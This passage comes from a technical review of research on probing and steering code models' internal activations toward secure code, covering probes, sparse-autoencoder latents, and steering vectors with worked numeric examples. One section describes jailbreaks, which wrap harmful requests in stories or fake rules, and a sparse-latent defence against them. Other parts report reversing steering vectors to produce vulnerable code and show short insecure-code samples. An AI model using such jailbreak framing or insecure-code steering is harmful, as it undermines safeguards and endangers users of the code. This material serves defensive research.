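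The questions also differed. Yu and colleagues asked for a one-word answer about code from a dataset, whereas Sandoval describes an open question about code the model has just written, with room for an explanation. An open question lets the model work through the code before answering, although the written verdicts in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* suggest that this doesn't always help. Sandoval's models also had to write a fix, which may be the easier part. *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that models repair known vulnerabilities more reliably than they detect them. The model has less to detect if the question suggests that something is wrong.

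The main claims of the two groups are compatible. Yu and colleagues find more information in a model's activations than in its answers, and Sandoval finds that the answers are better than the code. A model could easily have a good deal of information in its activations, express some of it when asked, and use even less when writing code.

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) supports the second half of this without depending on the final-layer explanation. Models wrote noticeably safer code when they first generated their own hints about possible vulnerabilities, provided the hints were relevant and precise. Because the models produced these hints themselves, they must have had some usable information that they weren't using by default. But hints weren't always enough. The study concludes that recognising a vulnerability is different from being able to act on it. This gap was most visible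 for flaws such as path traversal (CWE-22), where an attacker uses a file name to reach files outside the intended folder.

### Easy to compare, hard to classify

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) offer a reason the signal can look strong in one test and weak in another. They studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using only C code. Their main dataset has 1,618 pairs, each with the code before and after developers fixed a real vulnerability. They repeated the analysis on SVEN and on a third dataset with 4,101 pairs.

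Linear classifiers trained on activations from vulnerable programs distinguished one kind of flaw from another, such as injection from a buffer overflow, with a median AUROC of 0.877, where guessing gets 0.5. When the same kind of classifier was used to distinguish vulnerable programs from fixed ones, the best AUROC was only 0.648.

The first task is easier because a classifier can separate the two flaws by what the code does, which has little to do with security. Code with an injection flaw builds a command out of strings, while code with a buffer overflow copies data in memory. A classifier could presumably separate the fixed versions just as well. Where two flaws involve similar operations, as with different kinds of memory error, the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.72. The title of a related preprint, *What Code LLMs Know: Functional Identity Without Security Status*, describes the same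 contrast.

In the third test, Melo and colleagues compared each vulnerable program with its own fixed version. They computed a direction from the training pairs and checked it on pairs they had held back:

```
d = mean(vulnerable) − mean(secure), scaled to length 1

a pair is aligned if (v − s) · d > 0
```

Here v and s are the activations on the two versions of one program, and d is a steering vector with its sign reversed so that it points towards insecure code. Between layers 3 and 23, 87 to 88% of pairs were aligned, against 50% for a random direction. At layer 27, the last layer in the 7B version of Qwen2.5, this fell to 70%, and the direction was almost unrelated to the earlier ones. This could be the final-layer conflict that Sandoval describes, or the last layer may simply prepare the next token and drop information that isn't needed for it.

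An AUROC of 0.648 means that a randomly chosen vulnerable program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one about 65% of the time. The paired test checks for the same ranking but always compares a program with its own twin. A small example with made-up numbers shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose four programs have the following activations along d.

| Program | Secure version | Vulnerable version |
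|---|---|---|
| Date formatter | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Login form | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| File parser | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Image decoder | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The vulnerable version is always 0.5 higher, so all four pairs are aligned. Classifying a single program by its value is less reliable. For example, the program with a value of 5.0 is secure, but its value is higher than those of two vulnerable programs. The best cut-off, such as 5.25, classifies five of the eight programs correctly, or 62.5%. The vulnerable program has the higher value in 10 of the 16 possible pairings of a vulnerable program with a secure one, so the AUROC is 0.625.

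The values vary by up to 6 between programs for reasons unrelated to security, and the flaw adds only 0.5. Subtracting one twin's value from the other's removes everything they share. In the real data, too, most differences within pairs were small, and about 13% were negative.

The 79% that Yu and colleagues reported is hard to compare with 0.648 because their probes had several advantages. Each probe dealt with a single flaw, which reduced unrelated variation, the prompt contained examples, and some of the programs were in Python. The 7B model's probes were right 88% of the time on the four mostly Python flaws, but only 66 to 72% of the time on the five C flaws, depending on the version of the probe. The earlier study of Java bugs by Melo and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.89, but a rule that calls every function buggy gets 0.67 on a test set that is half buggy.

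The direction d may not be about security at all. Every pair contains an older and a newer version of some code, so d may partly capture what revised code looks like. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Testing it would require similar pairs from ordinary clean-up work, and they found almost no such data for C.

Length is another possible explanation, because the vulnerable versions in the main dataset were 20% longer on average. After the team corrected for length, the AUROC for single programs peaked at 0.64 to 0.66 across the eight models, practically the same as before. So length doesn't explain the weak signal in single programs. The team also takes this as evidence that the direction doesn't just reflect length, but doesn't report how many pairs would still be aligned after the correction.

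Models seem to rely on surface features to find vulnerabilities. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2026) found that a classifier given only classic code metrics, such as size and complexity, was as good at finding vulnerabilities as leading language models. When the researchers changed a metric, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount.

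These results don't limit what models can do with more context. Melo and colleagues point out that recent models find previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems on their own. The probes in their study were linear or very small nonlinear ones that read fixed activations from models of at most 15 billion parameters. A model that reasons step by step about a program can combine information in ways that these probes can't.

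### What paired differences mean for steering

Steering by a fixed amount doesn't require classifying programs. In the example, subtracting 0.5 along d moves every vulnerable program exactly onto its secure twin, even though no cut-off could have picked out the vulnerable ones. So a weak probe result for single programs is no reason to expect steering to fail. The same subtraction also moves the secure programs, taking the login form from 3.0 to 2.5, and whether that does harm depends on what else the direction affects.

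Steering only when a probe detects a risk is harder. With a cut-off at 5.25, this approach would miss the vulnerable date formatter and login form, and would steer the secure image decoder unnecessarily. Yu and colleagues' correction method uses probes this way, with a separate probe for each flaw.

Holding the activations along d at one value would be even worse. The secure programs average 4.0. Setting every program to 4.0 would move the vulnerable image decoder by 3.5, seven times the difference that the flaw makes, and would move the vulnerable date formatter 2.5 toward insecure code. Clamping a latent carries a similar risk if its activation depends partly on what the code does.

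Using matched pairs of programs also keeps differences unrelated to security out of the vector. Suppose a researcher instead uses unmatched programs, with the date formatter and login form as the secure examples and the file parser and image decoder as the vulnerable ones. The averages are 2.0 and 6.5, so the difference is 4.5, of which only 0.5 is related to security. The resulting vector would mostly push the model away from parsers and decoders.

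Melo and colleagues didn't use their direction to steer a model, so its effect on the code a model writes is unknown. They suggest using it in code review, where the existing code provides a second version to compare against. A monitor could compare the activations before and after an edit and flag any edit that moves them towards the vulnerable side. The same check would suit a coding agent that modifies existing functions, but not one that writes a new program.

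## Does suppressing sparse latents make generated code safer?

Suppressing sparse latents may make generated code slightly safer. The main evidence comes from THEA, a tool that reduced vulnerabilities by around 15% overall by changing representations inside Llama 3.1 as it wrote code, but these representations may not be SAE latents. In the closest test that definitely used an SAE, Tahimic and Cheng fixed fewer programs by removing a latent for incorrect code than by removing an unrelated one. Most of the wider dispute about steering with SAEs concerns ordinary text and jailbreaks, not code.

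### What THEA does and what it achieved

El Husseini, Izza and colleagues presented THEA in *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. Before generation, THEA examines the knowledge stored in the model to identify and separate the representations that contribute to vulnerable code. During generation, whenever the model is about to use one of these representations, THEA intercepts and modifies the access.

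THEA is therefore conditional, like ablating a latent and unlike adding a steering vector.

The team's abstract doesn't specify how they separate the representations. An SAE would be a natural choice, but phrases such as "knowledge stored inside LLMs" could also describe methods that treat a model's MLP layers as a kind of lookup table. The abstract also doesn't specify which size of Llama 3.1 they used, which layers they changed, how many representations they targeted, or whether THEA sets a risky representation to zero, makes it negative or replaces it with something else. If it replaces risky representations with safe ones, its results provide little evidence about the effect of suppression alone.

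The team tested THEA on 30 types of flaw and gave these reductions:

| Flaw | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 43% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 30% |
| Weak random numbers (CWE-338) | 11% |
| All 30 types | around 15% |

If the overall figure is a plain average, the 28 types other than buffer overflow and SQL injection averaged 13 or 14%, so a modest gain was typical.

The abstract doesn't specify whether these percentages are relative or in percentage points. "Reduces by 43%" most naturally means a relative reduction, so a flaw found in 50% of programs would afterwards appear in 28.5%. The overall figure of 15% is more ambiguous because the team calls it an "improvement". If a model starts with a vulnerability rate of 30%, a relative reduction of 15% lowers the rate to 25.5%, and a reduction of 15 points lowers it to 15%. If the improvement is instead a relative increase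 in the share of secure programs, from 70% to 80.5%, the vulnerability rate falls to 19.5%. A relative reduction in the vulnerability rate seems the most likely reading, and it would leave about 85 of every 100 vulnerable programs still vulnerable.

The scores come from Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval, which draws its tests from real open-source code and uses static analysis to look for insecure patterns. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reports that 96% of the programs the analyser flagged were insecure, and that it caught 79% of all the insecure programs. These error rates are tolerable when comparing two models, but more of a concern for a method like THEA, because the intervention may turn a pattern the analyser detects into one it misses.

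Static analysis can't show whether the code still works, either. El Husseini and colleagues report that THEA didn't degrade the model's performance or introduce new security risks, but the abstract doesn't describe the tests behind this claim.

### Weak random numbers

CWE-338 is the use of a predictable random number generator where security requires an unpredictable one:

```python
# vulnerable
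token = "".join(random.choices(string.ascii_letters, k=20))

# safe
token = secrets.token_urlsafe(20)
```

An attacker who can predict a password-reset token can take over the user's account. Python's `secrets` module is designed to generate unpredictable tokens, unlike `random`.

THEA reduced this flaw by only 11%. But El Husseini and colleagues found they could detect it reliably using what they had learned about the model's representations, so they suggest warning the user when THEA can't fully fix the code. If the detection result holds up, this is an example of a signal that is easier to use for detection than for steering.

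One possible reason is that `random.choices` is fine in a dice game or a simulation, and whether it is a flaw depends on what the number is for. A model can represent both the call and its purpose, and a detector can combine the two, but suppressing the representation of the call would also affect code for the dice game. Copying input into a buffer without checking its size is almost never right, which may be why THEA did better on buffer overflows. This explanation is a guess based on three flaws, and the number of test programs for each could matter just as much.

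El Husseini and colleagues go further and argue that models explicitly learn vulnerability patterns and actively use them when generating code. The 43% reduction supports this for buffer overflows, provided that an equally large change to unrelated representations doesn't have the same effect. For weak random numbers, most of the cause seems to lie somewhere THEA didn't reach.

### Why suppression is harder than amplification

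Even if amplifying a latent can produce a flaw, suppressing that latent prevents the flaw only if the model has no other way of producing it.

A latent may also activate on a risky pattern without helping to produce it. Suppressing such a latent would leave the flaw in place. It could even make the code less safe if the model uses the latent to avoid flaws or to correct them a few lines later. In that case, a researcher who wants safer code should amplify the latent, but couldn't tell this from its name alone.

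There might not be a suitable latent to suppress. *Dissecting the Black Box* found that Gemma 2 2B, when judging code, mainly recognises safe patterns rather than signs of a vulnerability. If models also write code this way, an SQL injection vulnerability results from the absence of a safe pattern, and there is no "injection" latent to suppress.

Even when a latent contributes to a flaw, it may be one of many that do. Goodfire often had to set several latents to negative values at once to prevent a behaviour in Llama. Information about the flaw can also survive in the SAE's reconstruction error, which researchers usually add back after changing the latents. Leaving the error out would also remove other information, including some that the model needs to write working code.

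Finally, removing a risky pattern doesn't supply a safe one. Suppose a model can build the SQL query by joining strings with `+`, filling in a template with `.format()`, or using a placeholder, and these options have scores of 3, 2 and 1. The first two are open to injection. The model converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The table shows the effect of steering that lowers the score for joining strings by 2, and of steering that instead raises the score for the placeholder by 2.

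| | Joining strings | Template | Placeholder | Vulnerable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67% | 24% | 9% | 91% |
| Joining strings lowered by 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 79% |
| Placeholder raised by 2 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 58% |

In this example, suppression reduces string-joining by more than two-thirds, as intended, but most of the lost probability goes to the other vulnerable option, so the vulnerability rate falls by only 12 points. An equally large push towards the placeholder lowers it by 33 points. The numbers are invented, and different starting scores could shrink or reverse the gap. But the example shows why a steering vector, which points towards secure code as well as away from insecure code, might work better than ablating a latent.

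Amplifying a latent for good code also causes problems. When Tahimic and Cheng amplified their latent for correct code, they broke more programs than they fixed. The latent most increases the scores of spaces, tabs and comment markers, which have little to do with correctness. When they removed its direction from the model's weights, the model often wrote only comments, or nothing. The comments were relevant to the task, so the model could still identify the task. The latent seems to be needed for writing code at all, not just for writing correct code.

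### AxBench and the case against SAEs

The doubts about SAE steering go beyond code. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well different methods make a model include a given concept in its answers. They concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, and that prompting the model works best.

A typical AxBench task might ask for a poem while steering the model towards baseball. GPT-4o then gives the result 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things, which are whether the English is fluent, whether the text follows the instruction, and whether it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

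```
score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)
```

and is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent poem about baseball scores 2. If steering damages the fluency so that it gets only 1 point, the score drops to 1.5. A perfect poem that never mentions baseball scores 0. Like the secure-pass rate, this prevents a method from making up for total failure on one measure by doing well on another.

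In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the fault lay largely with how the latents were chosen and labelled. AxBench used Neuronpedia's labels, which a language model had written. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They measured how often each latent in Gemma 2 9B was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this activity. They then filtered out latents whose directions seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them.

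On several forums, these latents did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. They still did worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, they got results close to AxBench's, so better selection probably explains much of the gain. Latents chosen by their method also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels. Filtering latents by their effect on the output helped only modestly.

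This is encouraging for anyone who can choose among concepts, but keeping only the 50 best matches shows how well steering works where the dictionary has a good latent. Someone who wants to prevent a particular flaw, such as SQL injection, can't switch to another concept, and the dictionary may have no good latent for that flaw. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

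Neither study tested generated code. One of the eleven forums was about computer science, but a latent could score well there by making the model talk about a topic. A latent that makes a model mention vulnerabilities in every answer would get the top concept score on such a benchmark. Both studies also tested adding a concept to the output, which, for the reasons above, is easier than removing one.

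### Sparse steering against jailbreaks

The best result for SAE steering so far comes from a different safety problem, defending against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, often by wrapping the request in a story or a set of fake rules. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called CC-Delta (context-conditioned delta steering).

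They pair each plain harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. They compare the latents only on the words of the request, which are the same in both prompts, so any difference must come from the surrounding text. For each latent, they average its activation over these words in each prompt and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.

Most of the differences are noise or side effects, so the next step is to choose latents. They discard any latent that changes in more than 95% of the pairs, because such a change probably reflects the format of the prompts. A statistical test then picks out the latents that shift consistently in one direction. They rank these by the size of the median shift relative to its spread and keep the top n. During generation, they add

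```
x' = x + α (Δ_1 d_1 + Δ_2 d_2 + ... + Δ_n d_n)
```

where Δ_i is the average difference for chosen latent i, d_i is its decoder direction and α is the strength. Some of the Δ_i are positive and some are negative, so the method raises latents that the jailbreak had lowered as well as suppressing those it had raised.

Everything inside the brackets is fixed in advance, so the intervention just adds one vector. In the toy model, latents 2 and 3 have directions (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). If their average differences are 0.5 and −1, and α = 2, the vector added at every token is (−1.2, 1, −1.6). Assogba and colleagues confirmed that this shortcut gives practically identical activations on real models. It also avoids running the SAE during generation, a process that had made the steering step 13 to 29 times slower.

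Sparse and dense steering differ mainly in how they choose the vector. An ordinary, dense steering vector includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, while CC-Delta, a sparse method, breaks the difference into latents and keeps only those that pass its test.

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,020 training pairs from five kinds of jailbreak. It gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than a dense steering vector on all four models, including against kinds of jailbreak not in the training pairs. On the three measures of usefulness, which were general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency, CC-Delta did better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. It still reduced the models' ability to follow instructions. A fine-tuning method reached higher peak safety on three of the four models,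 but it has no setting to adjust the trade-off afterwards.

The comparison somewhat favours CC-Delta. On three of the models, the team chose the layer where CC-Delta gave the best trade-off on validation data, then applied the dense vector at the same layer, which may not have been the best one for it. CC-Delta also has two settings, the strength and the number of latents, while the dense vector has only the strength. This gave the team more configurations of CC-Delta to choose from when they picked the safest one for each permitted loss of usefulness.

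The experiments by Assogba and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B are stronger evidence that the choice of latents matters. The trade-off between safety and usefulness worsened when they removed either the comparison of matching words or the statistical test, and removing both made the model safe but nearly useless. Good results also often required changing tens to hundreds of latents. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts at SAE steering, including AxBench, did badly because they changed only a handful and relied too heavily on automatic labels. They also mention that O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal latents in 2024, which increased refusals but substantially reduced the model's general performance.

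Other methods also combine latents instead of clamping one. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) lists several, including Feature Guided Activation Additions, which builds a steering vector by optimising over SAE latents.

### Would this work for insecure code?

Assogba and colleagues didn't test CC-Delta on code, but a researcher could adapt it by giving a model the same programming task with and without instructions to write secure code. They could then compare the latents on the words of the task and steer towards the version with the instructions. They could also compare latents on matched pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs, using the tokens that both versions share after the flaw, because the tokens before it have identical activations.

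There is reason to expect weaker results than with jailbreaks. The four models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak interferes with that behaviour, so removing the interference is enough to make the model refuse again. Insecure code is often what a model writes by default, so there may be no secure behaviour to restore. The adapted method would have to supply it, and how well it could do so presumably depends on how much safer the model's code becomes when someone asks for secure code.

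The statistical test would also let some unwanted differences through. If the fixed programs usually contain more error handling, the latents for error handling will shift consistently and pass. Discarding latents that change in over 95% of pairs removes only the most extreme cases.

### Using latents as warnings

Other SAE work on code aims to detect problems rather than steer generation, so it can't settle whether suppression works. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (2025) introduces PtTrust, a system for judging how risky a code model's output is. Its first stage trains an SAE on the model's internal states without labels. *SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to find vulnerabilities because, in the model's ordinary activations, signals about what the code does obscure the signal of a flaw. Melo and colleagues found the same imbalance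 in C code with linear probes.

Warning developers about bad code is a less ambitious goal than fixing it, but warnings need a low rate of false alarms. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using their latent for wrong answers both to warn developers and to decide when to steer. By their figures, it flagged about 98% of all programs, including nearly all of the correct ones. Steering only when it flags a program would be almost the same as steering every time, and would break almost as many working programs.

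The latent also doesn't seem to be a clean error detector, because the words whose scores it raises most are mostly variants of "none", mixed with fragments in several foreign languages. El Husseini and colleagues describe THEA's detection as reliable, but we would need to know how often it flags secure code to tell whether its warnings are more useful than the latent's.

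## Can steering vectors built from secure and insecure examples do the job?

Steering vectors can make a model's code safer, but usually only by a few percentage points. The best evidence comes from Wendlinger and colleagues' method, SCS-Code (Security Concept Steering), which raised the secure-pass rate of all six models they tested by 0.9 to 7.5 points on their main benchmark. Yu and colleagues' method, Mixture of Corrections, improved security by more than that on one model but by almost nothing on a larger one, and they didn't test whether the safer programs worked.

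### A vector for one flaw in a small model

The simplest case is SQL injection in Phi-1.5, which has only 1.3 billion parameters. Kirill Dubovikov built a steering vector for it in the LessWrong post *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* (2025). He collected 22 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that led the model towards safe code and one that led it towards vulnerable code. A safe prompt might list several queries with placeholders and stop in the middle of the next one. A vulnerable prompt might show a function labelled as an insecure example and ask for another like it.

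To choose a layer, Dubovikov ran both prompts of a pair and copied the residual stream at the last token from the safe run into the vulnerable run, one layer at a time. He then measured how far the next-token scores moved from tokens that suggest string-joining, such as `+` and `{`, towards tokens that suggest a placeholder, such as `?`. This test pointed to layers 21 to 23. But the next-token prediction depends only on the residual stream after the last layer at that position. Copying that vector from the safe run reproduces the safe run's prediction exactly, so the last layer has to score highly in this test.

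The steering vector is the usual difference in means between the safe and vulnerable prompts. The post describes multiplying the layer's output by the scaled vector, although the method it follows adds the vector to the output. The test set was 18 unfinished functions in several languages, including Python, C# and PHP, and another language model judged whether each completion was open to SQL injection. Steering at layer 23 raised the share of safe completions from 33% to 83%, or from 6 to 15 of the 18 functions if the model completed each one once. Reversing the vector made the model replace a placeholder with `.format(name)`. Steering did not harm a function that computes factorials or one that builds a greeting.

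The judge had instructions to ignore syntax errors, so 83% is not a secure-pass rate. One printed example is a C# function that should list the employees in a department. Without steering, the model concatenated the department's name into the query. With steering, it used a placeholder but also added `LIMIT 1`, so the query returns at most one employee. At twice the steering strength, the query degenerated into a long series of `AND?`.

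Those question marks suggest that the vector may simply raise the score of the placeholder symbol. It can do this without involving any representation of security because layer 23 is the last layer of Phi-1.5. That may be enough for SQL injection, where a single symbol often separates the safe version from the vulnerable one. It is less likely to help with a missing length check, because adding a single symbol can't supply one.

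### Steering only when a probe detects a risk

Mixture of Corrections covers nine kinds of flaw. Yu and colleagues start with the linear probes described earlier, one for each flaw, and give each flaw its own vector, which they call a correction. They try four ways to compute these vectors.

| Correction | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Group mean difference | Mean activation on secure programs minus mean on vulnerable ones |
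| Normal vector | The probe's weights for "secure" minus its weights for "vulnerable" |
| Reduced normal vector | The same, from a probe trained on compressed activations |
| Neural network | A small network that reads the current activations and outputs a correction |

The difference between the group means is an ordinary steering vector. The probe's normal vector is perpendicular to its decision boundary, so it gives the shortest path from the vulnerable side to the secure side. These two directions can be quite different, because a probe gives a lot of weight to any coordinate that reliably separates the groups, even if the gap is small, whereas the mean difference gives most weight to the coordinates with the largest gaps.

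The reduced version first compresses the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which they vary most. Yu and colleagues use it because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit noise when trained on about a hundred programs.

The neural network is the only one whose correction depends on what the model is currently writing. Yu and colleagues trained it on the tokens that differ between the vulnerable and fixed versions of a program, with a loss that combines three measures of error:

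```
loss = β1 × (distance from the secure version's activations)
     + β2 × (error in predicting the secure version's tokens)
     + β3 × (difference from the secure version's token probabilities)
```

During generation, the method works like this:

```
for each new token, with t tokens already written:
    s = activations at the chosen layer
    for each flaw j:
        if probe j classifies s as vulnerable:
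            s = s + α(t) × correction j
```

The factor α(t) shrinks exponentially as the output gets longer. Yu and colleagues added it because the corrections accumulated over a long output and made the text less meaningful.

Suppose the residual stream is (1, 2, 1), the correction for SQL injection is (1, 0, −1) and the correction for path traversal is (0, 1, 1). If only the SQL probe detects a risk at the first token, where α is 1, the stream becomes (2, 2, 0). If both probes detect a risk at a later token, where the stream is again (1, 2, 1) but α has dropped to 0.5, it becomes (1.5, 2.5, 1). The third number doesn't change because the two corrections to it cancel.

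The decay could be a problem in long programs. If α fell to 37% of its initial value after 50 tokens (an invented rate), it would be down to about 2% after 200, and steering would do almost nothing to correct a flaw near the end of a long function.

The method also depends on how well the probes work on unfinished code. Yu and colleagues trained them on finished programs, and the probes made a fair number of mistakes even on those. If each of the nine probes wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless states, independently of the others, at least one would be active on 87% of them. The condition would still reduce the average number of corrections on harmless code from nine to 1.8, so it could help even with mediocre probes.

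### What Mixture of Corrections gained

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They measured security as the percentage of generated programs in which CodeQL found none of the main flaws (the security ratio). They measured functionality on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems. Each cell gives the security ratio followed by the HumanEval score.

| Correction | 3B | 7B | 14B |
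|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 / 70.2 | 76.8 / 79.9 | 87.8 / 78.9 |
| Group mean difference | 84.7 / 73.9 | 84.0 / 81.4 | 88.5 / 80.2 |
| Normal vector | 83.3 / 74.5 | 84.3 / 82.0 | 87.5 / 78.9 |
| Reduced normal vector | 85.0 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 82.0 | 88.3 / 78.3 |
| Neural network | 84.9 / 70.8 | 85.7 / 81.2 | 88.0 / 82.0 |

The 7B model improved most. With the neural network, its security ratio rose from 76.8% to 85.7%, which cut the share of programs that CodeQL flagged by more than a third. Its HumanEval score rose from 79.9% to 81.2%, or about two more problems solved. The abstract pairs the 8.9-point security gain with a 2.1-point gain on HumanEval, but the HumanEval gain came from the normal vectors, which improved security less.

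Security barely changed on the other two models. The best correction raised it by 1.2 points on the 3B model and 0.7 on the 14B model, and the normal vector slightly lowered it on both. The 7B model started with the least secure code, so it had more room to improve, but the 14B model still produced flagged code 12% of the time.

The choice of correction seems to matter less than the choice of model. On the 7B model, the group mean difference and the normal vector were within half a point of each other. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) found a clearer difference in its own setting, where mean differences worked better than probe weights for every CWE tested. The neural network beat the mean difference by 1.7 points, which is a small gain for a method that needs extra training and labels for individual lines.

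HumanEval and the security test use different tasks, so these results contain no secure-pass rate, and the 85.7% could include programs that are secure only because they don't do what the task asks. HumanEval problems have little to do with security, which makes them a good test of whether the method damages ordinary code. Yu and colleagues suggest that HumanEval scores improve because buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable, so steering the model away from vulnerable code also steers it away from buggy code.

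They also removed parts of the method, using the normal vector on the 7B model.

| Version | Security ratio | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Without the condition | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| Without the decay | 85.8 | 69.6 |

The decay lowers the security score by 1.5 points but prevents a 12.4-point drop on HumanEval, which makes the method much more usable. The condition improves both scores.

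One version of the reduced normal vector also failed, with HumanEval falling to 19.8% and the security ratio to 6.3%. This seems to be because the step that converts the direction back to full size also adds the mean of all the activations, which has nothing to do with security. In the working version that mean cancels out, which is the main difference between the two formulas. Yu and colleagues instead see the failure as a sign of how intricate the model's activations are.

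The reverse tests are more worrying. To weaken security, Yu and colleagues subtracted all nine corrections from every token unconditionally. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and correction lowered the security ratio by five points or more. On the 7B model, subtracting the normal vectors raised the ratio from 76.8% to 80.4%. Adding the same vectors unconditionally had given 81.7%, so it made little difference whether they were added or subtracted.

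Yu and colleagues suggest that the nine corrections may partly cancel when summed, as in the example above. Cancellation would explain a weak effect but not one in the wrong direction. Almost any disturbance of this size may make the 7B model write code that CodeQL flags less often, for instance because the model leaves more functions incomplete. A control with random vectors would help to settle this, but they don't report one. The full method's 84.3% is higher than either figure, so the probes probably contribute to the result too.

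The corrections transferred poorly to other models. When the team applied the normal vectors from Qwen2.5-Coder to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size, the security ratio rose by 2.7 points at 3B and 0.3 at 7B, and fell by 5.4 at 14B.

Outperforming SVEN is weak evidence for Yu and colleagues' method, because SVEN doesn't seem to have trained properly on the models they tested. SVEN, the method that the dataset of matched programs is named after, trains a short sequence of vectors that goes in front of the prompt. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, reported that it raised the security rate of CodeGen 2.7B from 59.1% to 92.3%. In Yu and colleagues' version, it lowered the security ratio of the 7B model from 76.8% to 65.0%, and the training loss on the 3B model didn't decrease.

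### SCS-Code: a single vector from two-choice questions

Wendlinger and colleagues use one vector for all flaws and add it all the time. What is unusual is how they obtain it. They show the model two versions of a program, marked (A) and (B), one secure and one vulnerable, and ask which it chooses. The question doesn't mention security. They then append each answer in turn and record the activations at the answer:

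```
v = mean(activations after the secure answer
         − activations after the insecure answer)
```

Everything before the answer is identical, so length and programming style can't affect the difference directly, as they can when a researcher compares whole programs. The two answers also differ in their letter, so the team varied which letter marked the secure version. Suppose choosing the secure version adds 1 to the first coordinate and choosing the insecure one subtracts 1, while the letter A adds 3 to the second coordinate and B subtracts 3. The difference is (2, 6) when A is secure and (2, −6) when B is secure. The average is (2, 0), which contains only the security part.

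In Llama 3.1 8B, the letter was the largest source of variation. Secure and insecure answers separated along the next largest, and the separation was clear at layer 15. The vector may still contain more than security, because the secure version is usually also the more careful one and the model might be responding to general code quality.

The pairs came from a synthetic dataset of vulnerable programs and their corrected versions. A vector built from about 50 pairs aligned about 99% with the vector from the full dataset, so more pairs of the same sort would add little. But a different dataset gives a different vector. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1, vectors from three Python datasets had cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In StarCoder2, the similarities were at least 0.92.

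Wendlinger and colleagues also compared the vector with the activations at individual code tokens. In their printed example, the three tokens most aligned with the vector are in a function that hashes passwords securely, and a version using the outdated algorithm MD5 contains tokens whose activations point the other way. This is part of their argument that models are often aware of flaws while generating them, but the example doesn't show a signal before the model wrote the name of the insecure algorithm.

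The vector affects more than code. At three times the normal strength, Llama 3.1 emphasized safety and regulatory compliance more when asked how to plan an event. Similarly, the unsafe-code latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on pictures of people bypassing security measures.

To test whether security conflicts with correctness, the team built a second vector from correct programs and copies with subtle bugs. In general-purpose models, this vector was almost at a right angle to the security vector, with a cosine of 0.02 in Llama 3.1 and 0.09 in Llama 2. The cosines were higher in the code models, from 0.19 in Code Llama to 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. No model had a negative cosine, which would have meant that steering towards security also steered towards bugs.

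### How well SCS-Code works

To find the best layer, Wendlinger and colleagues added the vector at each layer in turn and counted how often the model changed its answer to the two-choice questions. In Llama 3.1, layers 13 to 15 had a strong effect, and early and late layers had almost none. They then steered most models at layer 12 or 13, and StarCoder2 at layer 15. They used the vector from the Python pairs for every programming language and added it at every token, including those in the prompt.

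One of the test prompts is a Python web function that records an order for shares. Steering in each direction gave these two queries, shortened here:

```python
# steered towards insecure code
"INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('" + username + "','" + ...

# steered towards secure code
"INSERT INTO orders VALUES (?,?,?,?)", (username, ..., 'buy')
```

The second query is safe from injection. It also stores a fourth value, the word "buy", which the first doesn't, so it works only if the table has four columns.

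The main benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 unfinished programs in Python, C and C++ covering 34 CWEs, with functional tests for each. A program counted as insecure if either of two static analysers flagged it. The table gives percentages without and with steering, and the last column shows the secure-pass rate with the vector reversed.

| Model | Working (pass@1) | Secure among working | Secure-pass rate | Secure-pass rate, reversed |
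|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 → 78.8 | 61.5 → 61.9 | 49.7 → 52.9 | 50.6 |
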